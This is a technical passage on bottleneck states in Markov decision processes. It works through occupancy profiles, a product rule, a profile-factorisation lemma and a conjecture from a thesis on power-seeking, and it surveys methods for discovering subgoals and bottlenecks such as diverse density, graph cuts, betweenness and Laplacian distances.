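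Geometrically, the inequality f(x) + f(y) + f(z) ≤ 9 · f(d) is a flat cut through the set of all lists of eight non-negative numbers that add up to 10. It excludes the list with 10 on x and 0 elsewhere, which no agent that starts in s0 can achieve. The inequality follows from the flow equations, so every achievable profile satisfies it, and adding it removes nothing from the polytope. In the example, every achievable profile satisfies it with equality, and both sides are zero if the agent stays home.

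We can also state the cut in terms of rewards. If x, y and z each have reward 1, d has reward −9 and everything else has reward 0, no policy can have a positive value, because the penalty for one visit to the door cancels the most reward the agent could collect beyond it.

When the agent can come back, the exact formula is more useful than the inequality. Suppose the agent repeats the loop s0, u, d, x forever. At γ = 0.9, it makes 2.36 visits to d and 2.12 to x. The inequality's upper bound is 21.2 visits beyond the door, which is more than the total of 10 across all states. The agent leaves the region after every visit to x, so L is 2.12, and the exact formula gives 9 × (2.355 − 2.120) = 2.12.

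The inequality is also weak if the agent can wait at the bottleneck. An agent that went to the door and stayed there would have 8.1 visits to d and none beyond it, while the inequality would allow 72.9. Here we can use D, the expected discount at first arrival, which we used earlier to test whether an agent needs b for high value. From its first arrival at b onwards, the agent has D/(1 − γ) discounted visits in total. It spends at least D of these at b, since the arrival itself is a visit. This leaves

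f(B) ≤ D/(1 − γ) − D = γ/(1 − γ) · D

No policy can reach the door before time 2, so D is at most 0.81. The total beyond the door is therefore at most 7.29, whether or not the agent can wait or return.

The effect of the delay depends strongly on γ. For an agent that goes straight through, the share of discounted time beyond the door is γ³, which is 12.5% at γ = 0.5, 72.9% at γ = 0.9 and 97% at γ = 0.99. In the long-run average, an agent that goes through a one-way door and stays beyond it spends all its time there, however long it took to arrive, so the bottleneck limits only whether the agent gets there. With the forced return from x, however, an agent that keeps going round the loop spends only a quarter of its time in x in the long run.

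Altman and Shwartz (1991) show in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that, under certain conditions, the corners of the set of long-run averages also come from deterministic policies. They credit earlier work by Derman and by Hordijk and Kallenberg for the finite case. But many of their results assume that under any memoryless policy there is a single group of states that the agent eventually enters and keeps revisiting. The eight-state example does not meet this assumption, since the agent can settle in h, x, y or z.

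### The product rule for reaching a target

For a single target behind b, we can calculate the best an agent can do in two parts. Let D*(s → X) be the largest expected discount at first arrival in X that any policy can achieve from s, counting runs that never arrive as zero. If every path from s0 to X goes through b, then

D*(s0 → X) = D*(s0 → b) · D*(b → X)

To prove this, let T be the time of first arrival at b and U the further time the agent needs to reach X. The discount on reaching X is γᵀ⁺ᵁ = γᵀ · γᵁ. Whatever happened before b, the average of γᵁ is at most D*(b → X), because the future depends only on the present state and the agent's choices. The average of γᵀ is at most D*(s0 → b), so the left-hand side is at most D*(s0 → b) · D*(b → X). An agent achieves this bound by following a best policy for reaching b and then a best policy for reaching X.

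In the example, the best factor from s0 to d is 0.81. The best factor from d is 0.9 to x or y and 0.81 to z, so the best factors from s0 are 0.729 to x and y and 0.6561 to z. Since the agent can stay in any of these states once it arrives, the largest possible entry for each state is 10 times its factor, which is 7.29 for x and y and 6.561 for z.

If there are several strict bottlenecks on the way, we can apply the rule repeatedly. The agent has to pass d and then y to reach z, so the factor is 0.81 × 0.9 × 0.9. When every action is deterministic, the rule amounts to adding the lengths of the two parts of the shortest path. It is more useful when outcomes are uncertain, because we can replace the factor for one part and keep the rest.

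The rule depends on b being a strict bottleneck. If the agent had a shortcut from u to x, it could still achieve the product by going through the door, but it might do better by taking the shortcut. With a strict bottleneck, the best way to reach b is also the first part of a best way to reach any target behind it. Profiles divide at b in a similar way, and the next section explains how the parts combine.

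### A door that often fails to open

Suppose now that each attempt to go through the door succeeds with probability 0.1, whether the agent is trying to reach x or y. If an attempt fails, the agent stays at d and can try again on the next step.

The agent still arrives at time 2, which contributes 0.81 to the entry for d. After each visit it is at d again on the next step with probability 0.9, and discounting multiplies this by another 0.9. The entry is therefore

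f(d) = 0.81 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.81/0.19 = 4.26

One in ten visits to the door leads through it, so G is 0.426. The total number of visits beyond the door is nine times this, or 3.84. With 1 for s0, 0.9 for the corridor and 4.26 for the door, the entries again add up to 10. The agent spends less time beyond the door because it spends more time waiting at it.

The product rule gives the same total. Let q be the best expected discount for getting through from d. On the next step, the agent gets through with probability 0.1 and stays at d with probability 0.9, so q = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9q), which gives q = 0.09/0.19 = 0.474. Multiplying by 0.81 for reaching the door gives 0.384, and multiplying by 10 for the time after arrival gives 3.84.

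Using the average delay of ten attempts instead would give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The correct factor is larger because γᵗ falls less with each further step, so runs in which the agent gets through early raise the average by more than long delays lower it.

The table gives the results for other probabilities at γ = 0.9.

| Chance that an attempt works | Expected discount from d to the far side | Visits to d | Visits beyond d |
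|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 1.47 | 6.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 4.26 | 3.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 7.43 | 0.67 |

A door that works half the time reduces the agent's time beyond it by less than a tenth, since a second attempt delays the agent by only one step. The loss is also smaller when γ is larger. For a door that works one time in ten, it falls from 47% at γ = 0.9 to about 8% at γ = 0.99, where the agent makes 89.0 visits beyond the door, compared with 97.0 for a reliable door.

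The unreliable door is still a strict bottleneck for {x, y, z}, because the arrows in the graph haven't changed. But it may no longer be a bottleneck for high value. With a reward of 1 on x and 0.5 on h, going through the reliable door was worth 7.29 and staying home 4.5. Going through the unreliable door is worth 3.84, less than staying home. Staying home becomes the better choice once the chance of success per attempt falls below about 0.14.

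### Randomising at the door

With a reliable door, the agent can divide its time beyond d in any proportion. If it goes to x with probability p and otherwise to y, it makes 7.29p visits to x and 7.29(1 − p) to y and z together. The total is always 7.29 because changing p affects where the agent ends up but not when it gets through the door.

The two ways through may also differ in reliability. Suppose going to x always works and going to y works one time in ten, and the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them on each visit to d. Its profile is an average, with unequal weights, of the profiles for always trying x and always trying y. In the formula Denardo and colleagues give, the weight on action a is f(d, a) under the randomising policy, divided by the f(d) the agent would have if it always took that action.

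Under the coin-tossing policy the agent has 1.36 visits to d, half of them with each action. The weight on x is then 0.681/0.81 = 0.84, and the weight on y is 0.681/4.26 = 0.16. The weight on x is larger because a failed attempt at y leads to another toss, which may send the agent to x. The total number of visits beyond the door is 0.84 × 7.29 + 0.16 × 3.84 = 6.74. This total is always a weighted average of the totals for the two actions, so no choice of probabilities can raise it above 7.29. Policies that use memory can't exceed 7.29 either, because they produce no profiles that memoryless policies can't.

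Randomising is useful when the agent must meet a condition while maximising a reward. Suppose, with the reliable door again, that it wants as many visits to x as possible but needs at least 2 visits to z. Each deterministic policy from s0 gives it visits to x or to z but not both. If it goes to y and on to z with probability 2/6.561 = 0.305, and otherwise goes to x, it gets exactly 2 visits to z and 5.07 to x. Denardo and colleagues prove that with K such conditions, if any policy can meet them all, some best policy is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. Here K = 1, and the two policies in the mixture need to differ only at the door.

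## How choices before and after a bottleneck combine

The product rule splits the best discount for reaching a target into a factor for getting to the bottleneck and a factor for getting from there to the target. Whole profiles split in a similar way if the agent cannot come back. Lemma F.75 of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the exact form.

### Splitting a profile at the door

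The lemma starts from one or more actions at a bottleneck. Consider every state the agent could ever reach after taking one of them, and call these the after states. For the two moves at the door d, they are x, y and z. The lemma assumes that the agent can reach the after states only by taking one of the chosen actions at the bottleneck. Any profile that takes action a there then has the form

f = f_rest + (1 − (1 − γ)‖f_rest‖₁) · f_a

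The before part, f_rest, lists the visits to every state except the after states, so it includes the bottleneck. Its entries sum to ‖f_rest‖₁. The after part, f_a, is the profile of an agent that has just taken action a, with time restarting at 0 on the next step.

The formula follows in four steps.

1. Any state the agent can reach from an after state is also an after state. Once the agent has taken a, it therefore never returns to the other states, and each run has at most one changeover.
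2. The state the agent lands in depends only on the bottleneck and on a, whichever route the agent used. What it does from then on gives the profile f_a, discounted by the time of the changeover.
3. The entries for the after states are therefore c · f_a, where c is the expected discount at the changeover, counting runs that never get there as 0.
4. Both f and f_a have the usual total of 1/(1 − γ). So ‖f_rest‖₁ + c/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ), which gives c = 1 − (1 − γ)‖f_rest‖₁.

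The multiplier c is the share of the agent's discounted time that remains when it steps through the bottleneck. At γ = 0.9, an agent that goes through u has a before part of 1 for s0, 0.9 for u and 0.81 for d. These add up to 2.71 out of a total of 10, so the remaining share is 1 − 0.271 = 0.729. If the agent then stays in x, the after part is 10 for x and 0 elsewhere. The entry for x is therefore 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, as in the table of profiles.

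The formula also works when the agent only sometimes reaches the door. For the agent that chose between h and u with equal probability, the part before the door adds up to 6.355. This leaves a share of 0.3645 and gives 3.645 visits to x, the same figure as earlier.

Any before part can combine with any after part. The agent's choices in s0 have no effect on f_a, and its choices at y have no effect on f_rest. The choice between x and y at the door affects only the after part, because by then the agent has made its one visit to d.

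### Counting the profiles

Since the parts combine freely, we can count profiles by multiplying. The agent has two routes to the door, through u or v, and three continuations: stay in x, stay in y, or go through y to z. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 profiles. Staying home adds only one more, for the total of seven found earlier, because its before part already adds up to 10. The remaining share is zero, so the after part makes no difference.

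The thesis illustrates the lemma with an environment that has three ways of reaching the bottleneck and three ways of continuing, which give nine profiles. A list of these six parts is only slightly shorter than a list of the nine profiles, but the difference grows quickly with several bottlenecks in a row. If an agent has to pass through ten one-way doors, with three ways of reaching the first and three ways of getting from each door to the next, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways of getting through all ten, and a list of 30 parts is enough to describe them.

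Multiplying the number of possible before parts by the number of possible after parts gives the number of profiles, but the visit counts in the two parts are not independent. The agent chooses the two parts separately, but a slower route to the door leaves a smaller share of visits for the states beyond it, which scales down the whole after part.

### What goes wrong when the agent can return

Suppose again that x leads back to s0 and the agent cannot stay in x. Then the after states include s0, where the agent begins, so the lemma's assumption fails.

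The conclusion also fails. At γ = 0.9, an agent that repeats the loop s0, u, d, x has 2.91 visits to s0, 2.62 to u, 2.36 to d and 2.12 to x. Suppose we combine the first three entries with staying in y, so that the remaining 2.12 visits are to y instead of x. No policy has this profile, because the agent can visit s0 more than once only by coming back from x, and the new profile has no visits to x. The agent's choices after the door therefore affect how often it visits the states before the door.

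We can restore the assumption by adding to each state a record of whether the agent has been through the door. The s0 that the agent returns to is then a different state from the s0 where it started, and the first passage is one-way. The list of after parts grows, because it now includes everything the agent does after returning. If the agent goes to x, it comes back to the new copy of s0 and again has seven courses. If it goes to y, it can stay there or move to z. This gives nine after parts and 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 profiles, compared with seven profiles without the record. The extra profiles come from agents that behave differently on their first and later laps, which a memoryless policy on the original states cannot do.

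An unreliable door also breaks the assumption, because a failed attempt can leave the agent at d, which makes d one of the states that may follow the attempt. If every attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the formula still gives the 3.84 visits beyond the door found earlier. But if going to x always works and going to y works one time in ten, an agent heading for x has 0.81 visits to d, while one heading for y has 4.26, so we can no longer take the before part from one and the after part from the other.

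### One number for everything beyond the door

The factorisation has a useful consequence for planning, which we derive here. Let W be the best value the agent can get from the after states, measured from the step on which it enters them. Taking the dot product of the lemma's formula with the rewards gives the value of any before part when the agent does its best afterwards:

V = f_rest · R + c · W

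Since c is never negative, the after part that gives W is best whichever route the agent took to the door. The agent can therefore plan its behaviour beyond the door without knowing anything about the states in front of it. To plan its route to the door, it needs to know W but nothing else about what lies beyond, not even how many states there are.

In the eight-state example, W cannot affect the choice between u and v, because both corridors take the same time. It affects only whether the agent leaves home. W can affect the route if we add a third corridor that is two states long, with a reward of 0.2 on each state. In this version, home has a reward of 0.3, every other state up to and including the door has a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9.

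| Course from s0 | Reward collected before stepping through | Remaining share c | Value if W = 3 | Value if W = 4 | Value if W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Long corridor | 0.34 | 0.656 | 2.31 | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Short corridor | 0 | 0.729 | 2.19 | 2.92 | 3.65 |

Staying home is best when W is below about 3.59. The long corridor is best from there to about 4.69, and the short corridor is best above that. The value of each course is a linear function of W with slope c, and the best value at any W is the highest of these lines. As W rises, the best course switches to lines with steeper slopes, so the agent never takes longer, on average, to reach the region when the region becomes more valuable.

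*Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 2013; first presented in 1998) uses the same shape to solve large MDPs in pieces. Parr divides the environment into regions and treats the states just outside each region as exits with fixed values. For a given policy, the value of a state inside the region is a linear function of the exit values. The state's best value is the maximum of these functions over policies, so it is convex and piecewise linear. In one example, a room has a single exit and a reward in the middle, and the agent has to choose between collecting the reward and leaving. Parr plots the value of a corner of the room against the value of the exit, and the best policy changes as the exit becomes more valuable.

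A planner can therefore prepare a short list of policies for a region without information about the rest of the environment. Parr tested this on a room with 25 states, four actions and two exits, where the agent's moves did not go as intended 20% of the time. The room has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. A list of 22 was enough for any exit values between 0 and 20, with an error of at most 0.001 in each one-step comparison. If every region meets the same standard, the combined plan's value is within 0.02 of the best possible at Parr's discount factor of 0.95. A simpler method, which solves the room separately for each point on a grid of exit values, would have needed 400 million policies for the same guarantee.

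With a two-way bottleneck, the reduction to one number holds only in a weaker form. Whatever the agent does before it first arrives at b, the best it can get from then on is V*(b), so V*(b) is still all it needs to know to plan that first approach. But we may not be able to calculate V*(b) from the region beyond b alone. With the return from x to s0, a reward of 1 on x and 0.5 on h, and γ = 0.9, the agent's best plan from the door is to visit x once and then go home, which is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 4.5) = 4.55. If the reward on h rises to 0.6, the value at the door rises to 5.27, although nothing beyond the door has changed. We therefore have to solve for the values on both sides together.

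### Several exits and several requirements

One number is enough because there is one bottleneck state and one quantity to maximise. If a region has two exits, the agent needs a value for each. If the door counts as two states, depending on whether the agent has a key, each state needs its own value. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, handle this in programs made of routines that call other routines. The calling routine passes the called routine a function that gives the value of each possible exit state. They show that in many cases this function depends on only a small part of the exit state, namely the variables that the called routine can change and the calling routine uses.

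Researchers in model checking, which tests whether a system can meet a formal specification, combine MDPs with several entrances and exits. They cannot tell which exit the agent should prefer without knowing what lies beyond the exits, so they calculate a Pareto curve for each MDP. The curve contains the combinations of exit probabilities where the agent cannot raise its chance of reaching one exit without lowering its chance of reaching another. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) describes how to calculate the best strategies for two MDPs joined in sequence from the best strategies for each.

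Joining the parts is harder when the agent can cross in both directions. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) points out that two parts without cycles can form a cycle when joined, since the agent may leave one part, pass through the other and come back. The return from x creates a loop in the example in this way.

An extra requirement has a similar effect to an extra exit. In the earlier example, the agent wanted as many visits to x as possible but needed at least 2 visits to z. To decide how to divide its time between x and z, the agent needs the set of trade-offs available beyond the door, scaled by the share of time left after the route it chooses, because the value W of the best single continuation does not determine that division.

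### Do non-dominated profiles factorise too?

Lemma F.75 covers all profiles, including dominated ones. But an agent can always achieve the best value with a non-dominated profile, and Turner's results about most goals rely on comparing sets of non-dominated profiles. It would therefore help if these profiles split at a bottleneck in the same way. In Conjecture F.77 of the thesis, Turner conjectures that combining non-dominated parts from before the bottleneck with non-dominated parts from after it gives exactly the non-dominated profiles. The thesis includes a partial proof and leaves the rest open.

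The original eight-state example is consistent with the conjecture, since all its before parts, after parts and complete profiles are non-dominated. For a harder test, add a third action at the door that leads to x or y with equal chance. If the agent goes through u, takes this action and stays wherever it lands, it has 3.645 visits to each of x and y. This profile is the average of going through u to x and going through u to y, so it is never uniquely best. If the agent instead moves on to z whenever it lands in y, its profile is the average of going to x and going through y to z, and is also dominated. With two corridors, the new action adds four profiles, all dominated, so seven of the 11 profiles are now non-dominated.

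Whether this is a counterexample depends on which after parts we compare. The new action has two after parts, one for staying in y and one for moving on to z. If we compare only after parts of the same action, neither of these is dominated, because a reward on y favours staying and a reward on z favours moving on. The equality then gives 11 non-dominated profiles, which is false. If we compare the after parts of all three actions, the two new ones are dominated because they are averages of the others, and the equality correctly gives seven.

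Whether the example satisfies the conjecture's premise depends on how the premise is read. It can be read jointly, as in the two-action lemma by Turner and colleagues, so that the agent must take one of the listed actions at the door to reach any of the after states. The example satisfies this version. The premise can also be read action by action, so that the door must be a bottleneck for the states after each action via that action alone. The example then falls outside the conjecture, because the agent can reach x by either the random action or the direct move.

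The equality holds in general if we assume the joint premise and compare across all actions. We did not take the following proof from a published source. The proof fixes γ without losing generality, because Turner and colleagues show that if a profile is uniquely best for some reward function at one discount rate, it is also uniquely best for some reward function at every other rate. The proof compares each before part with all the others, including those, like home, that never lead through the door.

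1. Suppose a profile that goes through the door is uniquely best for some rewards R. If another after part were at least as good as the one it uses, we could swap it in and get a different profile with at least the same value. So the after part is uniquely best among after parts.
2. By the same argument, the before part is the only one that maximises f_rest · R + c · W. Since c = 1 − (1 − γ)‖f_rest‖₁, this equals W plus the value of the before part when every state outside the after states has its reward lowered by (1 − γ)W. The before part is therefore uniquely best for these lowered rewards.
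3. Conversely, take a before part that is uniquely best for some rewards and leads through the door with positive probability, and an after part that is uniquely best for some other rewards. Let W be the value of that after part. Keep the rewards on the after states, and raise all the other rewards by (1 − γ)W. The increase exactly offsets the advantage of leaving more or less time for the after states, so the best before part is the same as it was on its own. The combined profile is then uniquely best.

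We can check the third step by combining the route through u, which is uniquely best when u has reward 1, with the part after the bottleneck that stays in x, which is uniquely best when x has reward 1. At γ = 0.9, W is 10, so we add 1 to the reward of every state that comes before x, y and z. The rewards are then 2 on u, 1 on s0, v, h, d and x, and 0 on y and z. Going through u to x is worth 10.9. Staying home and going through v to x are each worth 10, and every other path is worth less.

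If the premise holds action by action, the equality holds under either comparison, because two actions that are not equivalent then lead to separate sets of states. If an after part is uniquely best among those of its own action, we can make it uniquely best overall by giving a very low reward to every state reached through the other actions. The proof above then applies. So the equality fails only when the premise is joint and the comparison is within each action, as in the random-action example. Other authors appear to have published no proof or counterexample since the thesis.

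## Finding bottlenecks from a map or from experience

If we have the complete transition graph and know the start state, we can find every strict bottleneck for a target with the deletion test described earlier. Compilers use faster algorithms that find all the dominators in nearly linear time. But a learning agent usually has only a record of the states it has visited and the moves it has seen, and it may not know which targets will matter later.

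An incomplete record is missing some real arrows but contains no false ones. For targets it has already reached, the agent can therefore mistake an ordinary state for a strict bottleneck, but it can't miss a real one. Suppose again that corridor u has a weak wall, through which the agent falls into x one time in a thousand. Until the agent sees this happen, the door d looks like the only way to x. The agent has to be in u about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

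### Comparing successful and failed runs

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, work without a graph and look for states that an agent's successful runs have in common. They treat this as multiple-instance learning, where a learner receives labelled bags of items but doesn't know which item in a bag is responsible for its label. Each run is a bag, the states it visits are the items, and the label is success or failure.

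The score for a candidate state c is called its diverse density. Let pᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how closely the i-th state in a run matches c. Each run then contributes one factor, and the score is proportional to the product of all the factors:

- successful run: 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)
- failed run: Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

When only exact matches count, a successful run contributes 1 if it contains state c and 0 if it doesn't, while a failed run contributes the opposite. State c then scores 1 only if it appears in every successful run and no failed run.

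Suppose that in the eight-state example an agent succeeds if it gets to x, y or z and fails if it stays home. Once the record contains a failure, successes through both corridors, and successes that end in x and in y, the door is the only state that scores 1. But if only reaching x counts as success, runs that go through the door to y are failures, so the door scores 0 even though it is still a strict bottleneck for x. Ignoring the failures solves this problem, but then s0, the door and x all score 1. The first experiments with the method used only successes, and the experimenters excluded the states around the start and the goal in advance.

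A small sample can also mislead. If each successful run is equally likely to use either corridor, the chance that all n runs use the same one is 2¹⁻ⁿ, or one in 16 for five runs. That corridor would then score as high as the door. More runs don't help if the agent has learned to always use u, because the method then finds the states that policy always visits, which may not be necessary for success.

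Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, raise two further objections. The agent has to solve the task at least once, and usually many times, before the method can identify anything. The method also can't find bottlenecks that are not on the way to the goal. For example, if the goal is h, no successful run goes through the door. Stolle and Precup address the second problem by collecting runs from many tasks with different starts and goals, but their agent must first learn the best policy for each task.

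Given enough varied successful trajectories and no failed ones, diverse density finds the strict bottlenecks for the set of successful outcomes. If success means a return above some threshold, it approximates a bottleneck for high value instead.

### Cutting the transition graph

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002) build a graph whose arrows are the transitions the agent has seen, then look for a minimum cut, the smallest set of arrows whose removal separates a chosen source from a chosen sink. If each arrow can carry at most one unit of flow, the size of the minimum cut equals the largest total flow from source to sink, which standard algorithms can calculate quickly. The states on either side of the cut become the agent's subgoals.

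In the example, the minimum cut between s0 and z contains one arrow, either d → y or y → z. But if x, y and z together form the sink, every minimum cut contains two arrows. These can be both exits from the door, both entrances to it, or both entrances to the corridors. All three cuts are the same size, so size is no reason to prefer the door.

This matches the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which ties a bottleneck to a specific action. When each action has one certain outcome, cutting a single arrow corresponds to blocking one action in one state. To find strict bottlenecks, we need to cut states. We split each state into an entry and an exit, join them with an arrow that can carry only one unit, and let all other arrows carry any amount. The minimum cut for {x, y, z} is then the door alone. For {z}, it is either d or y.

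A minimum cut takes no account of how many states it separates, so a dead end such as h looks as important as the passage to a large region. Later methods therefore look for parts that have many internal links and few links between them. One measure of this is the normalised cut. Let c be the number of links between parts A and B, and let vol(A) be the number of link ends in A, counting both ends of any link inside it. The cost of the cut is

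c/vol(A) + c/vol(B)

If we ignore directions and self-loops, the example has eight links and so 16 link ends. Separating {y, z} from the rest cuts one link and leaves volumes of 3 and 13, so the normalized cut is 1/3 + 1/13 = 0.41. Separating {d, x, y, z} from the rest gives 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.50, and separating h alone gives 1.07. The cut between d and y has the lowest value, so both states are candidate bottlenecks.

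Checking every possible division takes too long in a large graph, so spectral methods use an eigenvector to find a good one. They assign a number to each state so that the average of its neighbours' numbers equals its own number times a fixed multiplier. Giving every state the same number works with a multiplier of 1 but doesn't separate the states. The next largest multiplier here is 0.76, and the numbers are 1 for h, 0.76 for s0, 0.36 for u and v, −0.21 for d, −0.28 for x, −1.08 for y and −1.43 for z. States that are well connected to each other get similar numbers. If we try a cut at each gap in this list, we find the same best division as before, between x and y.

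Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005) apply spectral cuts to small graphs built from short stretches of recent experience, so the agent never has to divide the whole graph. A state may be on the boundary in one local graph by chance, so the agent accepts it as a subgoal only if it has appeared in enough local graphs and was on the boundary in a large enough proportion of them.

### Counting shortest paths

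Şimşek and Barto argue that a doorway is useful because it lies between many pairs of places, and that dividing a graph into parts detects this only indirectly. They use a direct measure called betweenness:

B(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) · wₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of other states s and t, where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v, and wₛₜ is the pair's weight. When all weights equal 1 and paths follow the arrows, the states in the eight-state example have these scores.

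| State v | Pairs that contribute | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| d | s0, u and v to each of x, y and z | 9 |
| y | s0, u, v and d to z | 4 |
| u | s0 to each of d, x, y and z, at one half each | 2 |
| v | s0 to each of d, x, y and z, at one half each | 2 |
| s0, h, x, z | none | 0 |

The method selects local maxima, which are states that score higher than all their neighbours. Here it selects only the door. In their experiments, Şimşek and Barto also allowed ties, which would add h because h and its only neighbour, s0, both score 0.

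Adding nine more places like h made a randomly moving agent much less likely to visit the door, but it would leave the door's betweenness score at 9. Betweenness is therefore less affected by irrelevant alternatives than a visit count is.

Betweenness is still a graded measure, because it counts only shortest paths. If corridor v were two states long, all the shortest paths from s0 to the door would go through u, and u's score would rise from 2 to 4. But the agent could still reach the door through v, so u would not be a strict bottleneck for the door.

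The measure can also rank the neighbours of a doorway above the doorway itself, as it does in Şimşek and Barto's Rooms environment, a grid in which a doorway connects two rooms. If each room has n states, the doorway lies on the shortest paths between n² pairs of states in each direction. The cell next to it lies on the paths between the other n − 1 cells in its room and the n + 1 states beyond, which is n² − 1 pairs. A few shortest paths within its own room are therefore enough to rank it above the doorway.

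The weights let the measure reflect rewards. In tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto give a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring position lets the agent set up a fork, from which it can win on the next turn. In the eight-state example, if only x matters, we can count only the paths that end at x. If only h matters, we count only the paths that end at h, and the door scores 0. Weighted betweenness is closer to the definition of a bottleneck for high value, but it still doesn't measure how much value the agent would lose by avoiding a state.

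### Where cuts and shortest paths disagree

Şimşek and Barto's Shortcut environment is an open grid with one extra action that connects two distant cells. Many shortest paths use this shortcut, and the two cells at its ends are the local maxima of betweenness. Neither is a strict bottleneck, because the agent can always walk across the grid instead. Removing the shortcut doesn't separate the grid, so methods that divide the graph don't find these cells.

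In another of Şimşek and Barto's grids, the penalty for moving is 0.001 from a light square and 0.1 from a dark square. The pattern of squares creates low-penalty passages that work like doorways. Betweenness identifies these passages when it measures paths by total penalty instead of number of steps. Dividing the graph does not reveal them, because the links between neighbouring cells are the same as in an open room. The local spectral method found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial here, scattered at random. Both methods work in an ordinary grid with walls, so a test on two rooms can't distinguish a method that finds separate regions from one that finds efficient routes.

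Computing exact betweenness requires the whole graph. Şimşek and Barto also propose an incremental version that builds small graphs from short runs, finds the local maxima of betweenness in each, and accepts states that are local maxima often enough. It found the doorways in a grid with six rooms and the low-penalty passages in the grid with two kinds of square.

### Looking for sudden novelty

An earlier method by the same two authors, from 2004, looks for access states, which take the agent from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. It needs only visit counts and the order of recent visits. The novelty of a group of states is 1/√n, where n is the average number of visits to them. At each step, the agent divides the novelty of the current and following states by the novelty of the preceding ones.

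Suppose an agent has visited the cells on its side of a doorway an average of 16 times each, giving them a novelty of 0.25. If it then enters cells it has never visited, their novelty is 1, and the ratio of novelty after the doorway to novelty before it is 4. In the middle of a familiar room, the ratio stays near 1. The contrast at the doorway disappears as the agent becomes familiar with both rooms, so the method measures novelty over a short period and then resets the counts.

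The method relies on the agent wandering around a region before leaving it. In the eight-state example, the agent can't visit any state in front of the door twice in one run, so that side never becomes familiar. Keeping the counts between runs makes this worse if runs continue after the agent settles, because states such as x then collect a visit on every step and the ratio at the door falls below 1. The method misses the door because it measures something that varies by degree in the agent's experience, rather than whether the agent must pass through a state.

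The table compares the results for the example.

| Method | Input | States selected | Definition approximated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse density, with arrival in x, y or z as success | Labelled runs | d | Strict, for the successful outcomes |
| Minimum cut through states, with target {x, y, z} | Graph, start and target | d | Strict |
| Normalised cut | Graph without directions | d and y | Graded |
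| Betweenness with equal weights | Graph | d | Graded |
| Relative novelty | Visit counts in order | None reliably | Graded, relative to behaviour |

### Why large state spaces are difficult

Most algorithms for finding bottlenecks still start from a transition graph, as Klissarov and colleagues note in their 2025 survey. After finding a bottleneck, an algorithm typically defines a reward for reaching that state and uses it to train a skill. The bottleneck need not be a place, since picking up a key can open a new region just as going through a doorway can.

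Computing exact betweenness on an unweighted graph takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows. For a million states with four arrows each, that is about 4 trillion steps, and a video game can have far more than a million states.

In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. If every observation becomes its own node, each run is a separate chain of states, and every state in a chain is a strict bottleneck for the ones after it. To get useful results, we have to merge enough nearby observations to connect the chains, but not so many that the two sides of a wall become a single node. The choice of state description, which we discussed earlier as a problem for the definitions, therefore also affects how we build the graph.

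### Learned distances and merged states

In *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) replace the explicit graph with a learned map of distances. They train neural networks to approximate eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which states are linked. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate for every state. Earlier work used these coordinates directly, which can make a nearby state look far away. Wang and colleagues divide each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. With all the coordinates included, the distance between two states is then proportional to the square root of their commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back.

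They add up the distances from each state to all the others and define its centrality as 1 divided by this sum. They describe states with high centrality as bottlenecks, but then select the 20% with the lowest centrality. This appears to be a slip, because in the eight-state example the door, d, has the highest centrality and z, a dead end, has the lowest. If we ignore directions and set the distance between neighbours such as d and x to 1, the sums are 7.56 for d, 8.29 for s0 and 11.19 for z.

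The rescaled distances worked better than the unscaled ones in two mazes with 391 and 611 states and in two continuous mazes. With unscaled distances, the method selected some states away from the main routes and missed parts of those routes. But the method always selects 20% of states, so it reports bottlenecks even in an open room. The training data also covered the mazes roughly evenly, so the agent had already been through the passages it was supposed to discover.

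The method also assumes that the agent can reverse its moves. In the eight-state example the agent can't go back from x to s0, so the commute time between them is infinite unless we ignore the direction of moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that most Atari games contain irreversible moves. So the method is unsuitable for one-way bottlenecks, which are the ones that permanently remove options.

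*Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that finds bottlenecks where merging nearby states leaves the agent unsure what to do. The agent keeps two estimates of each action's value, one based on the current state alone and one averaged over nearby states. In the middle of a room, the same action is usually best in neighbouring states, so averaging gives the agent more data. Near a doorway, the best action often differs between neighbouring states, so averaging makes the choice less clear.

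At each step the agent compares the two estimates using a score called free energy. The score is lower when an estimate leaves less doubt about the best action, and includes penalties for departing from the agent's current behaviour and from the unmerged estimate. Whenever the better estimate changes from one state to the next, the agent adds one to the count for the state it just entered. An automatic threshold separates high counts from low ones, and a final step keeps only the local peaks.

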